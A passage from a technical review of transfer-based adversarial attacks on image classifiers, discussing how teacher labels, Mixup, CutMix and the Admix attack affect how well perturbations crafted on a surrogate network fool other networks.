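Shuffling part of the teacher's labels would test whether their information about similar classes improves transfer. For each CutMix image, an experimenter would keep the teacher's probabilities for the two source classes and shuffle the rest at random among the other classes. The labels would be exactly as confident as before, but an image containing a Persian cat would no longer tend to give other cat breeds extra probability. If transfer fell from 78% to about 60%, the information about similar classes would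 be responsible for most of the gain. If it stayed near 78%, that information would be unnecessary. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because shuffling also makes the surrogate a less faithful copy of the teacher.

Training the surrogate to copy a teacher that was itself trained with ordinary CutMix labels would test imitation more directly. Adversarial examples from such a teacher transfer poorly, but the teacher should still assign more probability to similar classes than to unrelated ones. The surrogate should do little better than 52% if imitating a standard network is what matters, and much better if information about similar classes matters.

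One existing experiment comes close to this. Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with mild adversarial training as the teacher for another ResNet-18. Targeted attacks made with the student had a success rate 7 to 18 points higher than those made with the teacher, depending on the target. So the teacher doesn't need standard training. But mild adversarial training already makes a network a good surrogate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a teacher that is a bad surrogate.

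### Later work on teacher labels

A limited search found no later study that ran either control. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) ran the closest test of label softness. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 as teachers, and varied the temperature, which divides the teacher's logits before they are converted to probabilities. A higher temperature gives softer labels.

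Softer teacher labels produced worse surrogates. Across the four students in the main experiment, PGD examples fooled a GoogLeNet an average of 94% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 87% at a temperature of 5. The softer labels did worse in all 24 comparisons, which covered three attacks, two learning rates and several ways of combining the teachers. A higher temperature makes the differences between wrong classes more visible in the labels, so transfer should have improved if only that information mattered.

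Pradhan and colleagues found that adding one-hot labels with a weight of 30% sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it always hurt. The difference may come from the dataset or from using two teachers. Pradhan and colleagues also used a perturbation roughly three times 8/255, attacked only one target and did not compare against a ResNet-18 with standard training. They trained their students without mixed images, so the results are evidence about soft labels in general and only indirectly about Mixup and CutMix.

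*Model Mimic Attack* (2024) takes imitation further by training the student on the target's own class probabilities, and it proposes an attack with a guarantee that its examples transfer. The attacker must be able to query the target and read those probabilities. Yang and colleagues' dark surrogate, by contrast, imitates teachers that were never the targets. Success with *Model Mimic Attack* would show that copying the target helps, but would not explain why copying some other network does.

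### Mixing images during the attack

Mixing can also help an attacker who leaves the surrogate's training alone. Admix, the attack by Wang and colleagues, adds a faint second image whenever it computes a gradient:

$$\tilde{x} = \gamma\,(x + \eta\,x')$$

Here $x$ is the image under attack, $x'$ is an image from another class, $\eta$ is 0.2, and $\gamma$ scales the brightness of the sum. A pixel with value 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes 220 before scaling. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over fifteen such images, one for each combination of three added images and five brightness levels. It keeps the original label, cat, for all fifteen.

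A momentum attack with perturbations crafted on Inception-v3 at 16/255 had a 43.6% transfer rate to Inception-v4. Averaging over the brightness levels alone raised the rate to 69.4%, and adding the other images raised it to 82.6%.

Plain Mixup, which mixes labels as well as images, barely improved transfer in the same role. Its average transfer rate over six targets was 26.4%, compared with 25.6% for the momentum attack, and the surrogate fooling rate fell from 100% to 71.8%.

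The mixed label can send the attack the wrong way. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label. Suppose the surrogate gives a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Label used in the attack | Gradient for the cat logit | Gradient for the dog logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 cat, 0 dog | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Mixed: 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog | +0.2 | −0.2 |

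The attack increases the loss with the original label by lowering the cat logit and raising the dog logit. With the mixed label, it does the opposite and makes the image look more like a cat.

Wang and colleagues changed the labels separately and confirmed that they matter. Plain Mixup worked better when they kept the original label, and Admix worked worse when they mixed the labels. The size of the added portion also mattered, since Admix with mixed labels still beat both versions of Mixup. Wang and Yin later showed that the added image doesn't need to be faint. When mixing a cat image with a dog image, for example, they split the loss into a cat part and a dog part and used only the cat part to perturb the cat image. Blending the two images on equal terms then gave better transfer than Admix without its brightness levels.

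The second image doesn't have to come from another class. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, Liu and Lyu (2024) blended regions from several transformed copies of the same perturbed image, again without mixing labels. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, their attack fooled a DenseNet-121 90.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best of five other attacks. They also changed the method for setting step sizes, so not all of this gain comes from mixing.

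Admix can improve transfer even though Mixup training reduces it, because Admix doesn't change the surrogate's weights. It averages gradients over varied inputs, which makes the perturbation less dependent on any one of them. Mixup training changes the gradient at every input, including the unmixed image under attack. Mixed labels harm transfer when used in the attack because they misdirect the fixed network's gradient, and when used in training because they change what the network learns.

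An attacker could run Admix on a surrogate trained with Mixup. Averaging over many images might restore some of the lost transfer, as it does for other attacks that overfit to the surrogate. But it might help less than usual, because a Mixup surrogate has already learned to lower its confidence when an image contains a faint second image. Wang and colleagues ran Admix only on networks without this kind of training, so their results don't show how much it would help.
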